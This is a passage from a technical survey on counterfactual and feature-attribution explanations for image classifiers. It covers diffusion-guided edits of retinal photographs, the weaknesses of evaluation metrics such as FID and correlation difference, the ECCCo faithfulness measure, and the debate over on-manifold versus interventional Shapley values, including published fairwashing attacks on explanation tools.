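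The angles alone are weaker evidence than they seem. Each gradient has 196,608 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always within one degree of perpendicular. Two classifiers could rely on the same visible features and still have nearly perpendicular gradients if most of each gradient is adversarial noise that the other doesn't share. Chance alone would also leave practically no pairs closer than 60°, so the 2.27% that are closer indicate that the two classifiers sometimes agree. The paired images and the random network support Farid and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than the angles do.

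### Lesions that vanish more easily than they appear

Medical images are a harder test because the relevant features are small and a doctor can judge whether they are right. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) applies DVCE to photographs of the back of the eye. The classifiers detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease whose early signs include tiny bulges in blood vessels and small spots of bleeding. The paper compares guidance by an ordinary classifier, by a robust one, and by the projection of the robust one onto the ordinary one.

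The ordinary classifier worked well only when the target was "healthy", where its guidance removed lesions about as thoroughly as the robust classifier and the projection did. When the target was "diseased", it added few or no lesions, and those it added were faint, while the other two produced clear ones. This comparison is based on example images, not a count of lesions.

Perhaps the diffusion model biases every image towards looking healthy, so it needs little help from a classifier to remove lesions but a lot to add them. Of the 46,921 photographs in the main training set, 82% showed healthy eyes. Ilanchezian and colleagues corrected for that by adding two smaller collections, mostly of diseased eyes, and by repeating diseased images until they were as common as healthy ones. But balancing whole photographs does not balance the small regions within them. Even a diseased retina is mostly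 free of lesions, so when noise hides a dot-sized lesion, plain tissue is still the most likely content of that spot. Participants in their user study also spotted edits towards "healthy" more easily than edits towards "diseased", possibly because the diffusion model smooths the image as it removes lesions.

With the projection and the setting used in the study, 14% of edits from diseased to healthy failed to change the classifier's label, compared with 1.4% of edits from healthy to diseased. With a stronger distance penalty, the figures were 27% and 4.1%. These rates seem to count against a general pull towards health, which should have made edits towards health the easier ones. However, a few new lesions can make an eye count as diseased, while an edit towards health may have to remove dozens, and the distance penalty pushes the edit to restore each one. The rates also describe projected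 guidance, so they can't settle what happened with the ordinary classifier.

The classifier could also be responsible for the asymmetry. In a diseased eye, the lesions are the evidence of disease, so a gradient that lowers the disease score has specific places to change. In a healthy eye, a new lesion could go almost anywhere, and adding faint noise may be an easier way to raise the score. A run without the classifier would help separate these explanations. If lesions fade as much when the diffusion model only noises and denoises a diseased eye, with the same penalty on distance, the generator is removing them. The preprint compares three kinds of guidance but doesn't include such a run.

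The same uncertainty affects features that never appear in the edits. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, the journal version of the study, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) report that no edit showed bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, a sign of advanced disease. Images with this bleeding were rare in the training data, so the generator may not have learned to draw it, or the classifiers may not have learned to use it. The edited image looks the same in both cases.

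In the user study, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the edited photograph from sets that also had two real ones. They succeeded in 36.3% of the trials with DVCE's images, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists found 90.4% of the edits made by an earlier method without a diffusion model. For the journal version, five ophthalmologists also graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs for disease. They correctly graded 81% of the real ones and 78% of the edited ones.

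Ilanchezian and colleagues used only edits that more than five participants in the first study had mistaken for real photographs, so the second result may not hold for the method's edits in general. The sample was also too small to rule out a sizeable difference in grading. Still, the two studies together are good evidence that the method can produce realistic images of eyes with signs of disease that doctors recognize, which is what matters for the paper's proposed uses in teaching and patient education.

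These results are not evidence about what the ordinary classifier has learned. All of the edits used the projection, so the robust classifier could have supplied the lesions, and a doctor would grade the image the same way whichever network supplied them. The paper also suggests using such images to check whether a medical classifier relies on shortcuts such as a hospital's logo. For that purpose, the faint lesions drawn under the ordinary classifier's own guidance may be more informative than the convincing ones.

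### Later methods without a second classifier

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 no longer use a robust helper classifier. Vaeth and colleagues stabilize the ordinary classifier's gradient by averaging it over many denoising steps, which cancels the part that keeps changing direction. They tested this on synthetic pictures of three kinds of sports ball. Without guidance, their classifier labelled 29.6% of the generated images as baseballs, close to the third expected if the three kinds were equally common. With guidance, it labelled 91.1% as baseballs. The images also became much more similar to real pictures of baseballs, as measured by a class-specific version of FID, so the gain did not come only from fooling the classifier.

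An ordinary classifier can therefore produce visible changes without a second one, at least when the classes are few and distinct. But the experiment generated images from pure noise, with no original photograph to stay close to. DVCE penalizes distance from the original, which favors invisible changes, so averaging might help less there.

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also avoid a robust classifier. They use a separate explanation algorithm to choose the region to edit, and prune the adversarial part of the target's gradient. Oueslati and colleagues build the classifier into the diffusion model, where it works with named concepts that a user can turn on or off. This removes the need for an outside helper, but the method then explains a classifier designed for the purpose rather than one already in use.

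Nobody seems to have repeated the random-network test on these newer methods. It would be especially interesting for LDCE, where a random network might still produce a recognizable edit. With a limit of 50°, the network's gradient should pass LDCE's agreement filter by chance at about 12% of positions. The gradients that pass would point roughly towards the class, with an average cosine of about 0.79 to the diffusion model's own direction, and LDCE would then scale them up.

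In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) regard dependence on a classifier as a weakness, because a classifier may rely on shortcuts. Their method compares two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, and separates the factors common to both sets from those specific to each. It then swaps only the specific factors and generates the new images with a GAN. He and Gori call these images visual counterfactual explanations. The images may well show how the two groups differ, but they would be identical for a trained network and a random one, because the method takes no classifier as input.

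## Are more realistic counterfactuals more faithful?

Most papers on counterfactual images evaluate their edits with some of the five scores in the table below. None of these scores compares an edit with what the classifier has learned, because we have no ground truth for that in a real network. An image editor could follow the instruction "make this person smile" flawlessly without any access to the classifier under study. Any competent smile classifier would classify nearly all of its pictures as smiling, and the pictures would look real, stay close to the original and change nothing else. The editor would do well on all five scores even though it would produce the same picture whichever classifier we were studying.

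| Score | What it measures | What can produce a good value without much help from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of edits that the target classifier assigns to the target class | A generator that draws the target class by itself |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | How well the overall statistics of the edited images match those of real ones | Any good generator, or no edit at all |
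| Closeness | Distance from the original in pixels, in perceived appearance (LPIPS) or in the identity of a face | Accurate reconstruction of the photograph |
| Attributes changed | Number of attributes, such as eyeglasses, that a separate network sees change | A precise image editor, or an edit too faint to see |
| Agreement | Share of edits that another classifier also assigns to the target class | A recognizable picture of the target class from any source |

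### Realism without the classifier

To compute FID, a network turns each image into a list of activations. The score compares the mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$ of these lists for real images with $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ for the edited ones:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2}\big)$$

The FID formula doesn't compare each edited image with its original or refer to the target classifier. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, point out that a good generator could therefore get a low (good) FID with samples unrelated to the inputs. DiME's results support this point, because the diffusion model accounts for nearly all of the realism. On equal numbers of successful edits, Jeanneret and colleagues measured an FID of 53.2 for the unguided version, which rarely flips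 the label, and 50.2 for the full method.

Edits can also get a good FID because they hardly change the image. On handwritten digits, Hvilshøj and colleagues compared Wachter and colleagues' pixel search, whose edits look like the original digit, with a generative method whose edits look like the new one. The pixel search scored better, with an FID of 50 against 91. On faces, the generative method scored better, with 98 against 206. Väth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they guided edits without a second classifier. Only the edits for the robust ResNet-50 were usually accepted by other classifiers, in about 70% of cases, and these edits had a much worse FID than the rest.

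A method can improve its scores by failing more often. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations* introduced DiVE, which searches the latent codes of a variational autoencoder. When Jeanneret and colleagues reran it on smiles, only 44.6% of its edits flipped the label. A longer search raised the flip rate to 92.0%, but the FID worsened from 29.4 to 36.8, and the share of faces that a recognition network matched to the original person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) reports that methods ranked in much the same order on pixel distance, LPIPS and FID. REVISE and an older method, CEM, had the best values, and both sometimes failed to find a counterfactual.

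*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains deepfake detectors, treats intermediate values of such scores as best, because a perfect match with the original means nothing was edited. It varies the strength of each method and compares methods at equal FID. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* instead computes FID with a robust network, so that adversarial changes no longer pass as realistic. Both improvements make realism and edit size easier to compare, but neither connects realism or edit size to the classifier.

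### Agreement with other classifiers

Agreement scores are meant to catch adversarial examples, which often fool only the network they were made for. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that even a realistic edit, one that stays on the data manifold, can flip the label by exploiting a local quirk that doesn't represent how the classifier behaves elsewhere. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses agreement as its main measure of fidelity, meaning how well an edit reflects how the model decides.

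But agreement is high when an edit changes a feature that both classifiers rely on. If the target classifier relies on a hospital's stamp and the second classifier doesn't, an edit that adds only the stamp counts as a failure, even though it is what an auditor needs to see. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) looks for edits that change the model's output while people still see the original attribute. These edits reveal the model's mistakes, but an agreement score penalizes them.

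The score also depends on the second classifier, as Hvilshøj and colleagues warned when they proposed a version of it. In their digit experiment, the second classifier agreed with 73% of the pixel-search edits. After they rescaled the pixel values and retrained the scoring networks to match, agreement on the same edits fell to 48%.

Asking people doesn't solve the problem. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automatic scores with human ratings on three datasets. Only the trust score correlated significantly with overall perceived quality, and the correlation was weak (0.31). The other six had correlations below 0.1. Even a score that matched the ratings perfectly would only measure which explanations people like, because people can't tell from an image whether the classifier used the features shown in it.

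### Correlation Difference

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed Correlation Difference because counting changed attributes penalizes an edit that correctly reveals several linked ones. Let $q$ be the attribute that the target classifier predicts, such as smiling, and let $a$ be any other attribute. A separate network $O$, the oracle, labels both attributes before and after the edit $M_q$:

$$\delta_a(x) = O_a(M_q(x)) - O_a(x)$$

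So $\delta_a$ is 1 if the edit adds the attribute, −1 if it removes it and 0 otherwise. Across all successful edits, $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$. The score compares it with $c_{qa}$, the correlation between the two attributes in the dataset's labels:

$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \left| c_{qa} - c^M_{qa} \right|$$

Lower scores are better. The target classifier affects the score only by determining which edits count as successful. The standard of comparison comes from the labels, so the method with the best possible score would reproduce the dataset's correlations, whatever the classifier does.

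Suppose half the people in a dataset smile, and lipstick appears on 70% of the smiling faces and 30% of the others, a correlation of 0.4. We edit 100 faces, adding a smile to 50 and removing one from 50. A generator that has learned this correlation adds lipstick to 8 of the faces that gain a smile and removes it from 8 of those that lose one. The correlation between the changes is also 0.4, so the Correlation Difference is 0, a perfect score.

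If the classifier uses only the mouth's shape, a faithful method changes lipstick only by accident, equally often in either direction. Its changes to lipstick and smiles then have a correlation of 0, and its score is 0.4. If the classifier instead relies heavily on lipstick, a faithful method's correlation might be 0.9, for a score of 0.5.

| Classifier | Correlation in faithful edits | Score of faithful edits | Score of edits that copy the data |
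|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores lipstick | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Relies heavily on lipstick | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

The method that copies the data scores best in both cases with the same edits. On CelebA, DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, so both are off by about 0.06 per attribute across the 39 other attributes. Jeanneret and colleagues take the narrow gap as a sign that DiME's lead in the number of attributes changed is misleading, and they may be right. But neither score shows that a method has found correlations the classifier uses.

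This criticism of Correlation Difference does not seem to have appeared in print. The closest published support is *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), which edits faces to change one classifier's output and measures how much the outputs of other attribute classifiers change. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the classifiers' predictions, but an edit aimed at one hardly affected the other. The paper concludes that the classifier does not use this correlation. Correlation Difference would count this as an error, because the edits do not reproduce the correlation in the labels.

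Later work still has this weakness. Farid and colleagues use a version of the metric that compares correlations between predicted attributes in the edited images with those in the originals, so a method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect score of zero.

*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) uses a more direct test on medical images. It trains a separate network to detect one known misleading feature, then measures how much that network's output changes between the original image and the edited one. A large change suggests that the disease classifier relies on the feature, but it could also occur because the generator changes the feature whenever it changes the disease. The result is stronger evidence if the change disappears when the test is repeated with a classifier known to ignore the feature.

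### Three ways to turn a 9 into a 7

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure faithfulness itself. Altmeyer and colleagues use three methods to change a handwritten 9 so that a simple digit classifier with over 90% accuracy labels it a 7. The pixel search of Wachter and colleagues returns an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method by Schut and colleagues, which greedily changes pixels to make the classifier more certain, returns what looks like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, returns a believable 7.

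The classifier assigns all three images to "seven" with very high probability, so we can't use its output to decide which one best explains the classifier. The REVISE image looks the most convincing, but it depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that methods like REVISE rely on the second network, rather than the classifier, to learn what a 7 looks like. The explanation can then look sensible even if the classifier has learned nothing sensible about 7s, and a user may trust the classifier when they shouldn't.

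Under their definitions, a counterfactual $x'$ for the target class $y^+$ is plausible if it is drawn from $p(x \mid y^+)$, the true distribution of images in that class, and faithful if it is drawn from $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution that the classifier with weights $\theta$ has learned for that class.

An ordinary classifier has no obvious distribution over images. Altmeyer and colleagues get one from its logits, the raw class scores $f_y(x)$ before the network converts them into probabilities. They treat the negative logit as an energy, $E_\theta(x \mid y) = -f_y(x)$, and images with lower energy as more probable, so that $p_\theta(x \mid y) \propto e^{f_y(x)}$. To draw samples, they start from random pixels and repeat

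$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon\, r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is fresh random noise. Each step raises the logit a little and then shakes the image. After 500 steps the result counts as a sample of what the classifier takes a 7 to be. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from a set of such samples. Its implausibility is its average distance from real training examples of the target class.

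ECCCo, the method they propose, does not use a separate generator. It starts at the original input and follows the gradient to minimize

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x', y^+) + \lambda_1\, d(x', x) + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class, and the second keeps the edit close to the original. The third pulls the edit towards low energy, or inputs that are typical of the class according to the classifier itself. The last term penalizes uncertainty, which ECCCo estimates with conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to find every label that the classifier can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and $\Omega$ grows with the number of these labels. The search stops when the gradient is close to zero or the search reaches the step limit.

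A variant, ECCCo+, searches over the main directions in which the training data vary instead of over pixels. This makes ECCCo+ a linear generator like the one in the hair-and-wrinkles example, so it still has a prior, though Altmeyer and colleagues reasonably call it mild.

The tests covered eight datasets. Each cell in the table gives unfaithfulness and then implausibility, and lower is better for both. The housing data come from a California census. The joint energy models are classifiers that also learned to generate realistic data from their logits.

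| Method | Housing, ordinary networks | Housing, joint energy models | Digits, simple network | Digits, LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 / 1.94 | 1.40 / 0.69 | 0.243 / 0.420 | 0.248 / 0.387 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 / 1.20 | 1.28 / 0.60 | 0.246 / 0.306 | 0.248 / 0.310 |
| REVISE | 3.96 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.248 / 0.301 |
| Pixel or feature search (Wachter and colleagues) | 4.04 / 1.13 | 1.71 / 0.99 | 0.247 / 0.344 | 0.249 / 0.335 |

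For the ordinary housing networks, the most faithful edits by this measure are also the least realistic, and REVISE makes edits much more realistic but almost no more faithful. For the joint energy models, REVISE's edits are both realistic and about as faithful as ECCCo's. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that realism and faithfulness coincide when the classifier has itself learned what realistic data look like, and that otherwise a faithful explanation should look unrealistic.

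The digit results are much weaker. For the simple network, implausibility varies by about 40% between methods, but unfaithfulness varies by only 2%. REVISE's edits score 0.248 and the near-invisible ones score 0.247. For LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network, REVISE and ECCCo tie. The measure therefore doesn't resolve the puzzle of the three 7s.

### Are the classifier's own samples a fair standard?

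A classifier's predictions don't determine its samples. Suppose we add the same quantity $g(x)$ to all of its logits. The probability of class $y$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{f_y(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}},$$

which is unchanged, because $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. But the distribution behind the samples, $e^{f_y(x)}$, is now multiplied by $e^{g(x)}$, which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this fact against explanations based on the gradients of single logits. It applies to Altmeyer and colleagues' measure too.

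Suppose an input has a single feature $x$, and two classes have logits $2x$ for "seven" and $-2x$ for "nine". Adding $-x^2/2$ to both logits gives a classifier whose samples for "seven" follow a bell curve centred at 2. Adding $-(x-10)^2/2$ instead gives a classifier whose samples for "seven" centre at 12. The two classifiers agree on every input, but a counterfactual at $x = 2$ has an unfaithfulness of about 0.8 for the first and about 10 for the second. If faithfulness concerns what a classifier uses to decide, two classifiers that always make the same decisions should not have such different scores.

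Real networks are less arbitrary than this. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that ordinary training doesn't reward a classifier for relating a shift shared by all its logits to the content of the image. Still, brightening an image did shift the logits of a robust classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training partly aligns the hidden distribution with the data by accident. When they trained a network to align the two more closely, its gradients became more structured, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. So the samples probably contain some information about what a network has learned, but nobody has shown how much of it affects the predictions.

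The standard is fairer for joint energy models. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which introduced them, describes the shared shift as an extra degree of freedom and uses it to model how probable an image is. After this training, the samples reflect something the network was trained to model, even if its choice between 7 and 9 doesn't depend on that.

Another difficulty is that Altmeyer and colleagues draw samples with far less noise than the sampling formula calls for. They set the step size and the noise separately, as is common in energy-based modelling, and use noise of 0.01 where the formula gives about 1.4 for their step size. This makes the procedure close to plain gradient ascent on the class score, which is how Nguyen and colleagues made their unrecognizable fooling images in 2014. The samples therefore show inputs near the peaks of the distribution rather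 than typical draws from it.

ECCCo also has a built-in advantage because it minimizes the same energy that defines the samples. We would therefore expect its edits to end up nearer to the samples than edits from methods that ignore the energy. The comparison confirms that the penalty brings edits closer to the samples, but it can't show that the samples were the right target.

If, as the theory holds, ECCCo's edits are realistic exactly when the classifier has learned realistic data, they should become more realistic as classifiers become better generators. *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?* (Pezzali, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that Altmeyer co-supervised, tested this on eight combinations of dataset and network. For each combination, Pezzali trained ten joint energy models and correlated their generative loss, which is lower for better generators,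 with the implausibility of their counterfactuals. The theory predicts correlations near 1, but they ranged from −0.63 to 0.51, and most were close to zero.

Pezzali also compared joint energy models with ordinary classifiers of the same design. The joint energy models' counterfactuals were more realistic in two combinations, less realistic in two and about the same in four. These results suggest that the neat pattern in the housing data may not hold generally, but they are not decisive because the thesis used default settings and left out the conformal term.

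### Transferring pixel values instead of generating them

Another way to keep a generator's biases out of an explanation is to avoid using a generator. The pixel-transfer method of Kelly and colleagues starts by explaining the medical images that the classifier labels diseased. A tool called ReX divides an image into four parts, covers different combinations of them with a fixed value and checks which of the resulting images keep the label. It subdivides the parts that matter, repeats the process from many random divisions and ranks the pixels by how much they contribute to the label. It then uses the ranking to extract a small set of pixels that is sufficient for the label when everything else is covered. A "complete" explanation must also be necessary, meaning that covering those pixels in the original image changes the label.

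To edit a healthy-looking scan, the method finds the most similar diseased scan and lists the distinct pixel values in its explanation. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan where that explanation is centred and moves each pixel inside it, step by step, towards the nearest listed value. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. A final step smooths the edges.

Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. They counted an edit as successful if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original. With complete explanations, 85% of the brain edits succeeded within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and 67% of the skin edits succeeded within 0.48. The GAN and the diffusion model they compared it with did worse at short distances. At longer distances, both generative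 methods succeeded more often on the skin images, but their edits changed much of the picture and sometimes showed a completely different lesion.

The GAN's edits were also far more similar to one another than the original images were. Kelly and colleagues infer that the GAN had learned to turn every image into nearly the same picture, perhaps because the classifier itself relied on a shortcut. An auditor who looked at only one edit could not have noticed the similarity.

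However, the success rates don't show that the counterfactuals are faithful. An adversarial example changes the label with a tiny change to the image and would probably beat every method in this comparison, but Kelly and colleagues didn't include one. The better argument for their method is that each edit can be traced to pixel values from a particular scan, so no second network could have generated them.

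Without a generator, the edits depend on other assumptions. The covering value is typically zero, which may mean black or mid-grey depending on how the software scales the pixels. A set of pixels that is sufficient against black may not be sufficient against grey, and a mostly blank scan is far off the data manifold, where the classifier's output may mean little. The list of brightness values also omits their arrangement, so if the classifier recognizes tumours by shape or texture, the edit can't show that. The available values and the location come from a reference image, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how varied these images are. Users can at least see and change each of these choices, which is much harder with the biases of a trained generator.

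### Editing the embedding instead of the image

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) presents DeX, a method that explains a classifier without generating an image. The classifier decides whether a photograph is private or public. Its input is not pixels but an embedding, a list of numbers that a model called OmniBind computes from the photograph. OmniBind also places text in the same space, so one can try to remove a concept from an image by subtraction.

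A vision-language model first describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags. DeX then tries every combination of up to three tags. For each combination $c$, it subtracts the embedding of a neutral phrase such as "a photo of object" from the embedding of a phrase that names $c$, and scales the difference to length one to get a direction $e_c$. It subtracts $e_c$ from the photograph's embedding $x$ and checks whether the classifier's output changes to "public". From the successful combinations, DeX selects up to three that differ from one another and balance high confidence and a small change well.

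DeX found at least one such explanation for 99.4% of private photographs in one dataset and 92% in another. But it has many chances to succeed, since seven tags already give 63 combinations. As a check, Baia and Cavallaro replaced the concepts with 200 random vectors. At least one random vector flipped the label for 22% of the photographs in the first dataset and 46% in the second. When they required a confidence of 0.7 in the new label, these figures fell to 3% and 26%, while DeX's rates stayed high. The concepts clearly flip labels more often than random vectors do, but in the second dataset a flip alone is weak evidence.

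Here the embedding model and its arithmetic replace the generator. If subtraction worked perfectly, the embedding of two concepts together would point in the same direction as the sum of their separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 for pairs and 0.53 for triplets, where 1 is perfect. Baia and Cavallaro consider this good, since synonyms of "car" average only 0.35, but the sum still leaves much of the joint embedding unexplained. Removing "baby" from an image also made it less similar to "one year old", so removing one concept can weaken related ones, as it can in a generator with entangled concepts. A typical edit is also large, turning the embedding by about 50 degrees, and there may be no photograph with the resulting embedding.

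Some of this matters less than it would for an image generator, because the classifier works on OmniBind's image embeddings and so inherits any association OmniBind makes between two things in images. This doesn't apply to the text embeddings, which the classifier never uses in normal operation. The classifier is linear, with a score of $w^T x + b$, so removing a concept by subtracting its vector $e_c$ changes the score by $-w^T e_c$ for every photograph. Photographs differ in how far they start from the decision boundary and in which tags the language models supply.

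Those tags limit what the explanation can contain. For a photograph of six people around a dining table, the description mentioned the people, but the language model left them out of the tags and kept the chairs, cups and backpacks. Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people is enough to make an image count as private in their data, but DeX's explanation for this photograph could not include them.

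## Should explanations stay close to real data?

Even a perfect generator would add wrinkles to a face when the classifier looks only at hair, because the two go together in real photographs. Whether those wrinkles are an error depends on whether an explanation should keep to realistic inputs. Researchers have argued about this most precisely for Shapley values, where the two positions lead to different numbers. A small example shows why they differ.

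### Two ways to leave out a feature

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its players. Imagine the players joining the team in random order. Each player's share is the average amount by which their arrival raises the earnings. To explain a model $f$, we treat the features as players and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With two features,

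$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

and $\phi_2$ has the same form with 1 and 2 exchanged.

A trained network needs a value for every input, so we have to fill in the unknown features somehow. On-manifold Shapley values fill them with values that are likely given the known ones. Interventional Shapley values, also called off-manifold or marginal, draw them from the data without regard to the known ones:

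$$v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. The interventional version can combine features that never occur together in reality.

The model $f = x_1$ scores faces by grey hair alone, and wrinkles are the second feature. As before, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. We now also assume that they follow bell curves with mean 0. To explain the output for a person with $x = (1, 1)$, we assign each feature a value. The two values must add up to 1, because this person's output is 1 and the average output is 0.

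| Known features | On-manifold output | Interventional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Hair | 1 | 1 |
| Wrinkles | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when wrinkles alone are known. People whose wrinkles are 1 have an average greyness of 0.8, and the on-manifold version uses that fact. The on-manifold values are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{hair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_{\text{wrinkles}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.4,$$

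and the interventional ones are

$$\phi_{\text{hair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_{\text{wrinkles}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.$$

The 0.8 is the same covariance that caused the latent search to edit wrinkles. For some people, the on-manifold value is even higher for wrinkles than for hair, although the model does not use wrinkles. At $x = (0.3, 1)$, the values are −0.1 for hair and 0.4 for wrinkles.

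### The case for staying close

Interventional Shapley values depend on how a model responds to inputs unlike any in its training data. For a handwritten digit, the calculation keeps some pixels and takes the rest from another digit, which produces scrambled strokes. Nobody has checked the model's responses to such inputs, and they may never matter in use. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem.

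They show the damage with an outlier detector. Each synthetic data point has 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five readings are centred on the opposite value. A detector learned to find these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a good explanation should give the first five features the five largest attribution values. The interventional explanations failed to do so for a quarter of outliers when the noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest. On-manifold explanations failed far less often. The interventional calculation mixes features from different points, which breaks the correlations among them and so creates new outliers of the kind the detector learned to find.

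A dishonest developer can also exploit these unrealistic inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked two popular explanation tools. SHAP estimates Shapley values, while LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many perturbed copies of an input. Slack and colleagues started with a classifier that predicted from race alone which of 6,172 defendants in Florida would reoffend. They then trained a detector to distinguish real records from perturbed ones, and combined the two:

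$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\psi$ uses only a feature unrelated to race. The combined classifier still judges real defendants by race, but most of what the tools see is $\psi$. Slack and colleagues report that neither tool then flagged race as important. Geirhos and colleagues' tampered network, which showed the Mona Lisa for "feather", works on the same principle.

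Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show that the trick works without a detector. In their example, a bank's classifier scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on being male and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. For every applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is then zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. In an explanation based on the gradient, gender now looks negligible beside the two financial features.

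They prove a general version for gradients and two related explanation methods. If the data lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold in a $D$-dimensional space, then for any classifier and almost any desired explanation, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on all the data and has nearly the desired explanation. After they rescale the gradients so that no entry exceeds 0.5, the mean squared error between the actual and desired explanations is at most $d/D$. With the highest estimate for ImageNet, 43 dimensions among 150,528 pixel values, this bound is about 0.0003. Explanations can be changed this much because training determines how a classifier responds to movement along the manifold, but almost all directions lead off it.

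To fix this, they keep only the part of the gradient that points along the manifold. In the bank's case, this means removing the component along $(0, 0.4, -1)$, which leaves about $(0.90, 0.09, 0.03)$ for both the honest and the manipulated classifier, so gender is visible again.

Frye and colleagues describe another case, one that could arise from good intentions. They trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same predictions for 98.5% of people. The new network's interventional value for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar on-manifold values.

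Whether the zero is misleading depends on what we mean by relying on sex. The network no longer uses that entry, but it can presumably get much of the same information from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this the indirect influence debate and finds that some researchers value explanations that detect such influence, while others consider them paradoxical. The on-manifold value is useful for investigating discrimination by proxy, but zero is correct if we want to know what happens when we edit only the entry for sex.

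### The case for leaving the manifold

The projection that exposes the bank also credits taxes in the honest classifier, which gives them no weight. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat this kind of error as a decisive objection to on-manifold explanations. In their example, two binary features are always equal and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by a half, and the on-manifold calculation credits each feature with a quarter, even though the model ignores the second.

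Their argument is causal. Observing that a person has wrinkles tells us something about the person's hair, but changing the wrinkle entry in the model's input does not change the hair entry. They distinguish a person's real features, which may influence one another in complicated ways that we don't understand, from the numbers typed into the program. These numbers cause the program's output, and we can set each of them independently. To find out what one of them does, we should set it and leave the distribution of the others alone, which is the interventional calculation.

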